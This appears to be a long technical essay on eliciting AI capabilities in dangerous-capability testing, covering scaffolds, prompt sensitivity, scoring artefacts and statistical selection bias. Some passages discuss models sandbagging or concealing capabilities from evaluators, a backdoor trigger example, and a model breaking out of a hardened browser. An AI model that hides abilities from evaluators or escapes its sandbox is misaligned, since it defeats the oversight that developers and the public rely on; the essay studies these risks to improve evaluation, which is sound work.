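# Eliciting AI capabilities across model versions, and how dangerous-capability tests come to underestimate them

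## Why a capability test shows only a lower bound

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and specialist firms run them too. Most of the models are large language models, networks whose billions of internal numbers, called weights, are set by training on text. Nobody can yet reliably determine a model's abilities from its weights, so evaluators give it tasks and score its answers. The score depends on the model and, often heavily, on how the evaluator set up the task.

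OpenAI encountered a clear case of this in July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. The low score looked odd because the same model had settled open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the program that connected the model to the games. The program discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the program also dropped the oldest moves.

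OpenAI switched on two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol that its own products use. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarises old history instead of deleting it. With no change to its weights, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scores roughly 48%. The model also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

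### What elicitation covers

Elicitation means everything an evaluator does to get a model's best performance on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". It cites research estimating that such methods improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training.

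The easiest way to elicit a capability is to change the prompt, the text that the model receives. An evaluator can reword the task, add a few solved examples, or ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The last of these can determine the result. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that the model Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of a set of maths problems right when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could reason first. There is some reason to doubt the 2%, because the model scored only 3% on a second task, labelling a text positive or negative in one word, where random guessing would score about 50%. The model scored zero with other answer formats, and the paper concludes that it cannot answer without reasoning. But scores that far below chance could equally come from replies that never contained a usable answer. In either case, a tester who saw only the 2%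 would have learned almost nothing about the model's ability in maths.

A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of steps (benchmark builders often say "harness"). The two settings in the ARC-AGI-3 case are one example. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an older one. On a security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. When another group put the same model into a new scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

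A test result also depends on the reasoning budget, the amount of text or computation a model may use on a task. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI has a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model it tested got to the end on a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so all of them would have failed with a limit of 10 million.

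Fine-tuning is the most extensive form of elicitation. The evaluator trains the finished model further, either on examples of the task or by rewarding success. This changes the weights, so strictly speaking the evaluator is testing a modified version of the original model. It still counts as elicitation because anyone who obtains the weights can do the same.

### Score, ceiling and budget

A model version is one fixed set of trained weights together with its settings; a single product name may cover several versions. The notation s(m, e) means the score of model version m under elicitation e. Every score depends on both. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI-3, provides an example in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives results for a later OpenAI model at six levels of reasoning effort, each with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only the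 notes it chooses to write. The other uses the provider's own features for keeping reasoning and condensing history.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider's features | Cost, standard scaffold (rounded) | Cost, provider's features (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
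| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

These twelve values of s for a single m range from 17.5% to 99.9%. Spending more did not reliably raise the score. The most expensive run scored 35.2%, and with the standard scaffold the model scored higher with no reasoning than with a little.

The capability ceiling is the highest performance the model could reach within a stated budget B of effort, data and computation:

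C(m, B) = max { s(m, e) : e costs no more than B }

The elicitation gap of a test is that maximum minus the score the test measured, C(m, B) − s(m, e). It cannot be negative for an e within the budget. The evaluator cannot determine the gap from the score alone, because that would require knowing C, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

The table also shows why a ceiling means nothing until B is stated. If B allows $20,000 and either scaffold, the ceiling is at least 99.9%. If B allows $30,000 but only the standard scaffold, the one qualifying run in the table scored 62.7%. The ceiling stops being useful when B is extremely small or large. If B covers a single bare question, the ceiling is the score on that question. If B covers unlimited data and computation, the evaluator could almost train a new model, and the result would reflect the trainer more than m. *When does capability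 elicitation bound risk?*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, makes a similar point with GPT-2, a weak model by present standards, which could probably be trained to switch to harmful behaviour whenever the year 2024 appears in its prompt. A claim such as "this model cannot break into a hardened network" is therefore incomplete without a stated budget, such as "in the hands of five skilled people with a month and $50,000".

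Suppose that danger begins at some score T. If any e within the budget yields s(m, e) ≥ T, then C(m, B) ≥ T, even if later attempts fail. A score below T shows only that the e tested fell short, because C(m, B) < T requires every e within the budget to score below T. Evaluators try a small fraction of what is possible. Twenty wordings of the prompt, five scaffolds and six levels of effort already make 600 combinations, before any tools or fine-tuning.

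A success doesn't prove an ability if the model saw the answer in training or exploited a loophole in the scoring. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the company worried that solutions had leaked into the training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that staff then built a second set from 20 more recent serious flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which it could not have recalled from training. Even a genuine success shows only that the model can do the task as set, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that it is unclear how far an ability in one context carries over to another.

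Failures do carry some information, in proportion to how good the elicitation was. A month of failure by a strong team should change a reader's opinion far more than one failed run with an untried prompt. Zeros are the least informative results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risk, compares the two OpenAI models on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the challenges it grades Easy and from 17% to 39% on the Hard ones, but both models scored zero on the Elite challenges. The stronger model may have been one good scaffold away from its first Elite solution or a long way off, and its score would be zero either way. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, reasonably describes any such result reported without its elicitation as a claim about a testing configuration.

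### Bounding a person and bounding the model

Redwood Research defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on what a model might do in a given deployment. A test result alone gives only a lower bound, so the upper bound depends on added assumptions about who or what will be drawing out the ability. Redwood separates two purposes that call for different assumptions.

Human-bounding elicitation tries to set an upper bound on what a human adversary could get from the model by having a red team play the attacker. The attacker's means in effect determine B, and the team has to search that space at least as well as the attacker would. The evidence is therefore a comparison of the team's labour and skill with the attacker's. Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to use the model and is probably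 more skilled person for person. AISI likewise varies its elicitation to imitate attackers with different expertise and computing resources.

No red team can match the whole machine-learning research community, which keeps publishing better scaffolds and training methods. Redwood proposes repeating the tests as methods improve. That works only while the weights stay on the developer's secure servers, where the developer can still react to a bad result.

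Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the risk that inputs in real use might trigger behaviour in the model that the tests never brought out, without anyone trying to cause it. A model might underperform in tests because it is sandbagging (underperforming deliberately), because it kept an aversion to harmful tasks even after its developer trained it to comply with everything, or because it is imitating how a human would do the task when it has a better way of its own. The number of hours a red team spent on testing doesn't rule out any of these causes. The developer has to list the ways in which the model could underperform and show, for each, either that training has removed it or that it was unlikely in the first place. A general aversion to harm would show up throughout training, so mixing dangerous tasks into the training data will probably remove it, but a habit that appears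 only on the task being tested could survive.

A test report that mentions only the size and talent of its red team addresses how much outsiders could get out of the model, but not whether the model was holding back. Conversely, fine-tuning might establish that a model was not holding back on a task, yet a criminal group with a better scaffold could still get more out of it than the testers did.

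### What a safety decision does with the result

Several AI companies have policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. A rule-out claim is a conclusion, based on a test, that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the claim holds up, the company can proceed with the model under its existing safeguards.

GPT-6 Astra shows what happens when a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI's policy sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Nobody had yet shown that Astra met the threshold, but this uncertainty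 was enough for OpenAI to act. It expanded its safety testing, slowed development of the model and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, after the model had, among other things, broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying machine.

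A false rule-out claim would have led the developer to release that model with safeguards designed for a weaker one. Most of the people harmed by such a mistake have no part in the decision, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. Treating a harmless model as dangerous also does harm, because it delays a product and hinders people doing legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some honest users at launch, including security staff trying to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and attackers can exploit the flaws that defenders miss. But a company can loosen a restriction later, whereas it can't undo the theft of a database, so it makes sense to ask for more evidence before accepting a rule-out claim than before rejecting one.

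*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for cyberattacks, argues that restricting access is a rational hedge if a provider cannot put an upper limit on what others will get its model to do. The provider should also publish its test result as a lower bound and describe how it elicited the model's capabilities, so that others know which methods it did not try.

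### Whether tests can rule anything out

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities within the current paradigm. There is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the best possible result, and models have repeatedly gained abilities after release through new scaffolds and further training. They add that language models can learn from material in the prompt, so a model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks while working on the task. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the weaker claim that current tests are "not yet sufficient" to rule out a given harmful capability, which leaves open the possibility that better tests could.

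*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formalizes part of the argument as a theorem. The proof describes the model and the evaluator by which inputs each can tell apart. If a model confuses two inputs that the evaluator can distinguish, it must answer both the same way, and an evaluator who tries both will detect this. But a model that draws every distinction the evaluator draws, and others too, can answer as though it drew fewer, and the evaluator cannot detect this from its answers. Behaviour can therefore establish only a lower bound on what the model can distinguish, unless the evaluator assumes that the model is cooperating. The theorem covers only telling inputs apart, which is necessary for an ability but not sufficient. It also assumes that the model can compute whatever reply it needs, which real models may fail to do. The theorem therefore shows that this kind of concealment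 is possible in principle, but not how often actual models manage it.

Barnett and Thiergart themselves set out the best reply, which is that evaluators don't need to find a model's true maximum capability. For misuse, they only need to get more out of the model than attackers can, and they can have advantages in doing so. They can test a version without refusal training, so that refusals don't mask its capabilities, and they can fine-tune it for the dangerous task. An outsider who can only reach the model through a company's website can do neither. If evaluators with these advantages fail, a weaker attacker will probably fail too.

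The advantage disappears once the weights leak or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart note that experts think a determined state could steal weights from leading companies. A state's own teams may also be better than the evaluators. The reply also doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester brought out.

A rule-out claim is therefore worth little unless it specifies the attacker, the budget and the state of security. Barnett and Thiergart asked for this kind of openness in an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024). In the usual procedure it describes, developers start from a threat, identify precursor abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, test for those precursors with proxy tasks, and halt development if a model succeeds at the tasks. Each step rests on an assumption that could be wrong even when the elicitation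 is excellent. For example, a precursor might appear at the same time as the dangerous ability it was supposed to precede.

### A new version and an old test suite

When a new model version arrives, often with little time before release, evaluators usually reuse their existing tests, with the prompts, scaffold and token limits that worked best on the old version. A prompt tuned on an earlier version and reused unchanged is an inherited prompt.

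Evaluators have a good reason to reuse a test setup, since keeping everything constant makes two model versions comparable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends keeping the scoring the same in every case. Its advice on prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. To find out what a model is capable of, an evaluator has to find the conditions that suit that model, because a prompt that works badly on it reveals little about its ability.

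A score equals the ceiling minus the elicitation gap, so the change in score between two versions equals the change in the ceiling minus the change in the gap. Suppose the old version has a ceiling of 50 and, after months of tuning, a gap of only 5, so it scores 45. The new version has a ceiling of 70, but the inherited prompts suit it badly and leave a gap of 30, so it scores only 40 despite being much more capable. An evaluator who has only the two scores cannot tell this case from one in which the new version is weaker.

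## Measuring how much the prompt changes the score

Prompt sensitivity is how far a model's score moves when the prompt changes but the task does not. An evaluator can measure it on a single version before comparing two. If twenty sensible prompts all score between 44% and 46%, a twenty-first is unlikely to score much higher, and the evaluator can put the remaining effort into tools or fine-tuning. If the scores range from 10% to 70%, the score from any one prompt is a poor guide to the model's ability.

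### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Evaluators mostly vary the wording of the instructions, the order of solved examples, the answer format, and the system prompt. Including solved examples in the prompt is called few-shot prompting, while zero-shot prompting includes none. Changing the answer format can mean numbering the options instead of lettering them, or asking for a single letter instead of a full reply. The system prompt contains standing instructions that come before the user's message and may assign the model a role.

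The model version, tasks, tools, token limit and scoring rule should stay the same across prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also requires prompt variants to share the answer format and level of reasoning, so that they all measure the same thing. That rule is right for averaging over prompts. Someone looking for a model's best performance will want to try different formats and amounts of reasoning, but should report those results separately from those from paraphrased prompts.

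A paraphrase can also change the task by accident. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which asks models what they would deal with first in a given situation, one model rewrote each of 285 questions. Two other models independently checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, read naturally and really differed in wording. Any objection from either model excluded the rewrite, which left 262.

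### The first measurements

The best-known early measurements concern formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates equivalent versions of a prompt with different separators, spacing, capitals and numbering. They kept the solved examples and their order fixed, and tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With only ten random formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, across 320 formats, the median gap was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. In a separate experiment on classifying stereotypes in short passages, deleting the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

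Sclar and colleagues also checked whether good formats cluster together. They made two small changes in a row to a format and looked at whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, as it would if the three accuracies were in random order. An evaluator who improves a format one tweak at a time therefore has little advantage over one who tries many unrelated formats.

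In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording instead. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and discarded the 10 to 16% that a human checker found faulty, leaving roughly 200 paraphrases per task. They also included 14 tasks that already had human-written paraphrases, so the study covered 39 tasks, 20 models and 6.5 million scored answers. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two paraphrases ranked the models in largely opposite orders. Each accuracy figure came from at most 100 examples, so chance must account for some of this, but a significance test still found statistically significant differences between paraphrases on 21 of the 25 tasks.

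Running hundreds of prompts on every task is expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, cut the cost with a method from educational testing that they call PromptEval. It gives each prompt i a quality θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ, and models the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

The evaluator runs a small, balanced sample of prompt and question pairs, fits the θs and βs to the results, and uses them to predict the remaining pairs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, this method recovered the distribution of scores over 100 prompt templates with about as much compute as two ordinary runs. The middle of the distribution was easy to estimate, but the extremes needed more runs, and the top extreme matters most for a dangerous capability.

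Polo and colleagues also ran the full set of templates on 15 open models. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points, but averaged over all 57 subjects the differences were small. A dangerous-capability test usually covers one narrow field, so the single-subject figure is probably the better guide.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

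All these studies relied at least partly on automatic scoring rules that can make a change of format look like a change in ability. One such rule, exact matching, marks a reply wrong unless its text matches the expected answer. Another, likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options and doesn't use the text it would write. Sclar and colleagues used likelihood scoring for most results and a form of text matching for GPT-3.5. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching on most of their tasks.

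Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from such rules. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, and scored the answers both by the usual rules and with a second language model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-2 had a standard deviation across templates of 28 points under likelihood scoring and half a point with the judge. Model rankings also became more consistent across templates, with the average rank correlation among four open models rising from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 means an identical order).

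The comparison changes two things at once, because the judge read answers the model had written out, whereas under likelihood scoring the model writes nothing. But the result on MATH, a set of competition problems, also supports accurate scoring as the remedy, whether by a judge or a parser. There the conventional parser, which extracts the answer from a reply, recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, and its scores were as stable as the judge's. Where a test has to keep likelihood scoring, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes scoring several paraphrases of each answer option and counting only the most likely one.

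Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, isolated the scorer's effect more cleanly. Their scorer read only the first character of each reply. This failed on chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, because the replies began with words such as "Let" or "First". They repaired the scores in two ways. One searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is". The other added "Final answer:" to the end of the model's reasoning and had the model produce one letter.

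| Model | Mean of four other prompts | Chain-of-thought, first character | Same replies, searched for an answer | Same reasoning, final letter requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

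The last column shows that asking these models to reason does almost no harm, and that two of them improve. The first two columns alone would make it look very harmful. The same paper also reports a 92-point spread between prompts for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on a simple sentiment task. It used the first-character scorer there too, so that spread may well be another artefact.

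The wording of a judge model's prompt can also affect scores somewhat. Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 differently worded prompts and found that the ranking of four similar models changed in 36% of them. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a judge's structured scoring form with a one-sentence instruction cut its agreement with the known correct verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 points in one pairing of judge and tested model, but the effect differed in another pairing. An evaluator should therefore keep the judge's prompt fixed and check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

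### What remains on reasoning models

Prompt wording barely affects the scores of some reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering without being asked. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of these models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three conditions: a bare question, a system prompt that assigned an expert role and a method, and a system prompt that allowed only a letter as the answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. A formal test confirmed that each model's scores were equivalent to within two points.

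However, scores have little room to vary when a model answers nearly everything correctly, and a test near the limit of a model's ability could give a different result. Ku could not establish equivalence for two small models that scored around 60%. Noise can also easily be mistaken for sensitivity to the prompt. On a 77-question test, one of these models scored 53% with the bare question and 70% with the letter-only prompt, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, the same prompts gave 63.2% and 62.7%.

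Two other studies found no reliable effect of wording, though neither measured problem-solving. *ReasonIF* (2025) compared how well three reasoning models followed formatting rules in their reasoning under two wordings. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* tested four models with vetted paraphrases and found no reliable shift in their priorities.

By contrast, *AlienBench* (2026) found large effects on recent models. In this benchmark, models try to produce structurally novel output, which judges score. Across six wordings of the prompt, the mean score of GPT-6 Astra ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 and that of Claude Opus 5.5 from 3.8 to 6.6. The median rank correlation between two wordings was 0.75, so the wording often changed which model scored higher. Because the task has no right answer, part of the shift could come from models following a slightly different request. The result is therefore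 a weak guide to tests where success is easy to define, such as breaking into a server, but a fairly good guide to judged tasks, such as writing a persuasive message or a research plan.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested seven open models zero-shot, with chain-of-thought, and with chain-of-thought plus solved examples. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, they noticed that the correct option was A in all 500 questions. After they shuffled the options and repaired the prompt and the parser, Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 60.2% zero-shot, 41.8% with chain-of-thought, and 69.8% with chain-of-thought plus solved examples. Some of that difference probably still comes from the format, because the chain-of-thought prompt asked for reasoning but allowed only the answer in the reply.

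A stable average can also hide changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. Gemma-2 got the same mark under every template on only 52% of the questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Guessing could explain this, since a small model that guesses among four options will often change its answer with the wording. But GPT-4.1-mini got the same mark under every template on only 68% of the MATH problems, where guessing is a poor explanation because there are no options to choose from. Gains on some problems cancelled losses on others, so the average hardly moved. When testing for a dangerous capability, a model that solves a problem under only some wordings should still count as able to solve it, because an attacker can reword the request.

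### Which summary answers which question

The mean score over prompts describes ordinary use, where people phrase requests in many ways and few tune their wording. The spread shows how reliable the model is across wordings. The score on the best prompt, confirmed on fresh tasks, is relevant to the capability ceiling, because an attacker with time to experiment will keep whichever prompt works. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In a rhyming task from Mizrahi and colleagues, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B came first on their best wording, with 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% over all wordings. A safety report that gave only the mean would have badly understated what a persistent user could get from these models.

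Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile of the distribution as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, the median as typical performance, and the 5th percentile as what an unskilled user might get. Percentiles are more practical than the gap between the best and worst scores, which tends to widen as the evaluator tries more prompts. In Sclar and colleagues' data, going from ten formats to twenty would widen the gap by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Anyone who reports this gap should therefore also report how many prompts they tried.

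### Why the best of twenty prompts looks better than it is

Suppose that an evaluator writes twenty prompts that are in fact equally good, each with a true accuracy of 40%, and scores each on its own separate set of 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points.

Some prompts will score higher because they happen to get easy tasks or lucky answers. The largest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt should score about 40 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 49%, and the worst about 31%. An evaluator who didn't account for chance would report an 18-point spread for a model that isn't sensitive to the prompt.

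Statisticians call this the winner's curse. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains, the error arises from choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the more realistic case in which some prompts really are better. Leaving aside errors that all the prompts share, the best-looking of K prompts overstates its true value by

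(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between prompts, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.87 when K is 20). If the prompts are equally good, h² is zero and the formula gives the 9 points above. If real differences have the same variance as the noise, h² is one half, σ rises to 6.9 points, and the top-scoring prompt still looks about 6.5 points better than it is.

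Testing all twenty prompts on the same 100 tasks reduces the 9-point error, because an easy set of tasks then raises all the scores together instead of putting one prompt ahead. If the scores of any two prompts have correlation r, the error is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.8 it is about 4 points, and if every prompt solved the same tasks it would be zero. The final score would still be uncertain by 4.9 points in either direction, because the 100 tasks might be easier or harder than usual.

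Held-out tasks remove the bias. The evaluator sets them aside while tuning prompts and uses them only for the final score. The luck that made one prompt win does not carry over to these tasks, so in the example its expected score there is 40%. For this reason, Mizrahi and colleagues recommend confirming the best prompt on new samples.

An inflated score can do harm in a safety test, even though it errs on the side of caution. An evaluator who thinks that tuning gained 9 points, when it gained nothing, may stop looking for better methods too soon. An inflated score for the old version also makes the new version look weaker by comparison. And a score above a danger level proves that the ceiling is above that level only if the score is accurate, and the highest of twenty noisy scores is not accurate.

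### A procedure for one version

With a suite of 300 tasks, for example, the evaluator sets aside 200 at random, balanced by type and difficulty, before anyone tunes a prompt, and leaves 100 for tuning. Tasks based on the same scenario should stay on the same side of the split, because a prompt tuned on one will probably suit the others. Any solved examples for few-shot prompting should come from the tuning side. The evaluator should also check the answer key for patterns like the one Manik and Wang found.

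About a dozen vetted prompts are enough to estimate the mean score and its typical variation across prompts. Hua and colleagues got closely matching results on ARC-Challenge from 12 templates and from more than 100. Finding the best prompt takes more candidates, but most can be dropped early. To find the best of roughly 175 wordings for OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues tried all of them on 10 examples, the top 100 on 10 more, and only the top 10 on the rest.

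Repeated runs are necessary because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and, as *ReasonBENCH* (2025) points out, most providers offer no way to fix the random seed. Evaluators also need to try different prompts. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), which had models pick genes from experimental data, some models gave nearly the same list every time they saw one prompt and a very different list for a similar one. Repeating each prompt a few times also lets the evaluator separate variation between runs from variation between prompts. If a judge does the scoring, collecting new answers is better than judging old ones again, because *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that variance between answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance between repeated judgements.

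However, repeats soon stop helping much. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated that stable differences between tasks accounted for 59% to 95% of the variation in scores on a coding benchmark, depending on the model. More repeats average out only the remainder. For a model with a true accuracy of 40%, one run on each of the 200 held-out tasks gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. If those shares apply, three runs per task would reduce it to between 3.0 and 3.4 points, and unlimited runs could not reduce it below 2.7. Three runs per task is a sensible default, and any money left over is better spent on more tasks.

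To choose among the finalists, the evaluator can run each prompt several times on the tuning tasks and rank them by mean score minus a penalty for uncertainty, as *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) suggests. The penalty is a multiple of σ/√K, where σ is now the standard deviation over K repeats, and it lowers the rank of a prompt that did well because of one lucky run. The evaluator should test only the winner on the held-out tasks, because scoring all three finalists there and reporting the best would reintroduce the selection error.

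Many dangerous-capability suites have too few tasks to set most of them aside. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead proposes splitting the same tasks many times, each time choosing a prompt on one part and scoring it on the other, then averaging the results. In its tests, this method's error stayed between −0.09 and −0.03 points. PromptEval had much larger errors in the same tests because it estimates how a fixed set of prompts performs and does not correct for choosing the highest-scoring one.

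The evaluator also has to separate wrong answers from answers that the scorer failed to read, which requires keeping every reply in full. A score far below chance, such as the 3% that Kimi-K2.5 got on a choice between two labels, is a warning sign. The evaluator should then count the replies that yielded no answer and those that stopped at the token limit, and report both separately from wrong answers. A second parser or a judge can reread the same replies, and a person can settle any disagreements between the two scorers. Asking for the answer on a marked final line also helps. When Manik and Wang did this on ARC-Challenge and allowed brief reasoning before the answer, the average accuracy of four models with chain-of-thought rose from 57.9% to 89.3%, though the reasoning may account for part of the gain.

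Their results for Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning show what rereading the replies can and can't correct. On zero-shot ARC-Challenge, the strict parser gave the model 30.3% and a more lenient one gave it 84.9%, so most of the apparent errors were formatting failures. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, replies were limited to 512 tokens. The strict parser found no answer in 96 to 98% of them, and the lenient one gave the model a score of only 45 to 51%. Some of the remaining replies may have reached the limit before giving an answer, in which case no parser can recover one. The evaluator needs to rerun those problems with a higher limit, and until then should record them as missing rather than wrong.

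## Carrying prompts over to a new model version

The procedure above produces the best prompt an evaluator could find for one model version. Each part, such as a solved example or an instruction to reason, was included because it raised that version's score. The next version may respond differently to every part, and the evaluator can't know in advance which parts will still help.

### How a technique's value changes

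Let t be a prompting technique and 0 the plain prompt, which contains only the task and the required answer format. On version A, the technique gains s_A(t) − s_A(0), where s_A(t) is short for s(A, t). From version A to version B, its value changes by

Δ = [s_B(t) − s_B(0)] − [s_A(t) − s_A(0)]

Suppose A scores 40% with the plain prompt and 50% with the technique, while B scores 60% and 52%. The technique's gain falls from 10 points to −8, so Δ is −18. An evaluator who ran only the inherited prompt would see scores of 50% and 52% and conclude that the new version is barely better, even though the plain prompt shows a 20-point improvement.

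A technique that helped A may be redundant on B because B already does what the technique prompted A to do. B then scores 60% with or without it. Keeping the inherited prompt wastes some tokens, but B performs no worse than it would with the plain prompt.

The technique may instead be harmful, as in the example, where the inherited prompt hides at least 8 points of ability.

The technique may also be unavailable because the new interface no longer allows it. For example, an evaluator might have written the first words of the model's answer to stop it from digressing, and the new interface might reject such requests. Then s_B(t) and Δ are undefined. If the technique would have raised B's score to 70%, the test underestimates it by 10 points, or by far more if the requests fail and the scorer counts the failures as wrong answers. The gap matters most if an attacker might have stolen the weights,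 since they could then use the technique without the interface.

Δ alone isn't enough to decide what to do with a technique. A technique that adds 10 points on A and 4 on B has a Δ of −6 but is still worth keeping. Points are also a poor measure near the top of the scale, because no technique can add 10 points to a score of 96%. The share of errors removed is a fairer measure there. A gain of zero on B doesn't prove that a technique is redundant, because B may not be following it. The evaluator has to read some of B's replies to check whether it is.

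### Medprompt on a reasoning model

Medprompt, a method that Microsoft researchers developed for medical questions, shows how differently the parts of one elaborate prompt can age. It has three parts:

- **Chosen examples.** A program converts each test question, and a pool of solved questions, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then puts the closest solved questions into the prompt.
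- **Chain-of-thought.** The examples include reasoning that GPT-4 wrote. The researchers discarded any example whose reasoning led to a wrong answer, and found that the rest worked better than explanations by human experts.
- **Voting.** The model answers the same question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the majority answer counts. Researchers call this ensembling.

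On MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, GPT-4 scored 78.9% zero-shot, and GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 90.2%. Some of that rise may come from the change of model. The comparison is cleaner for GPT-4o, which scored 84.4% zero-shot and about 92% with Medprompt.

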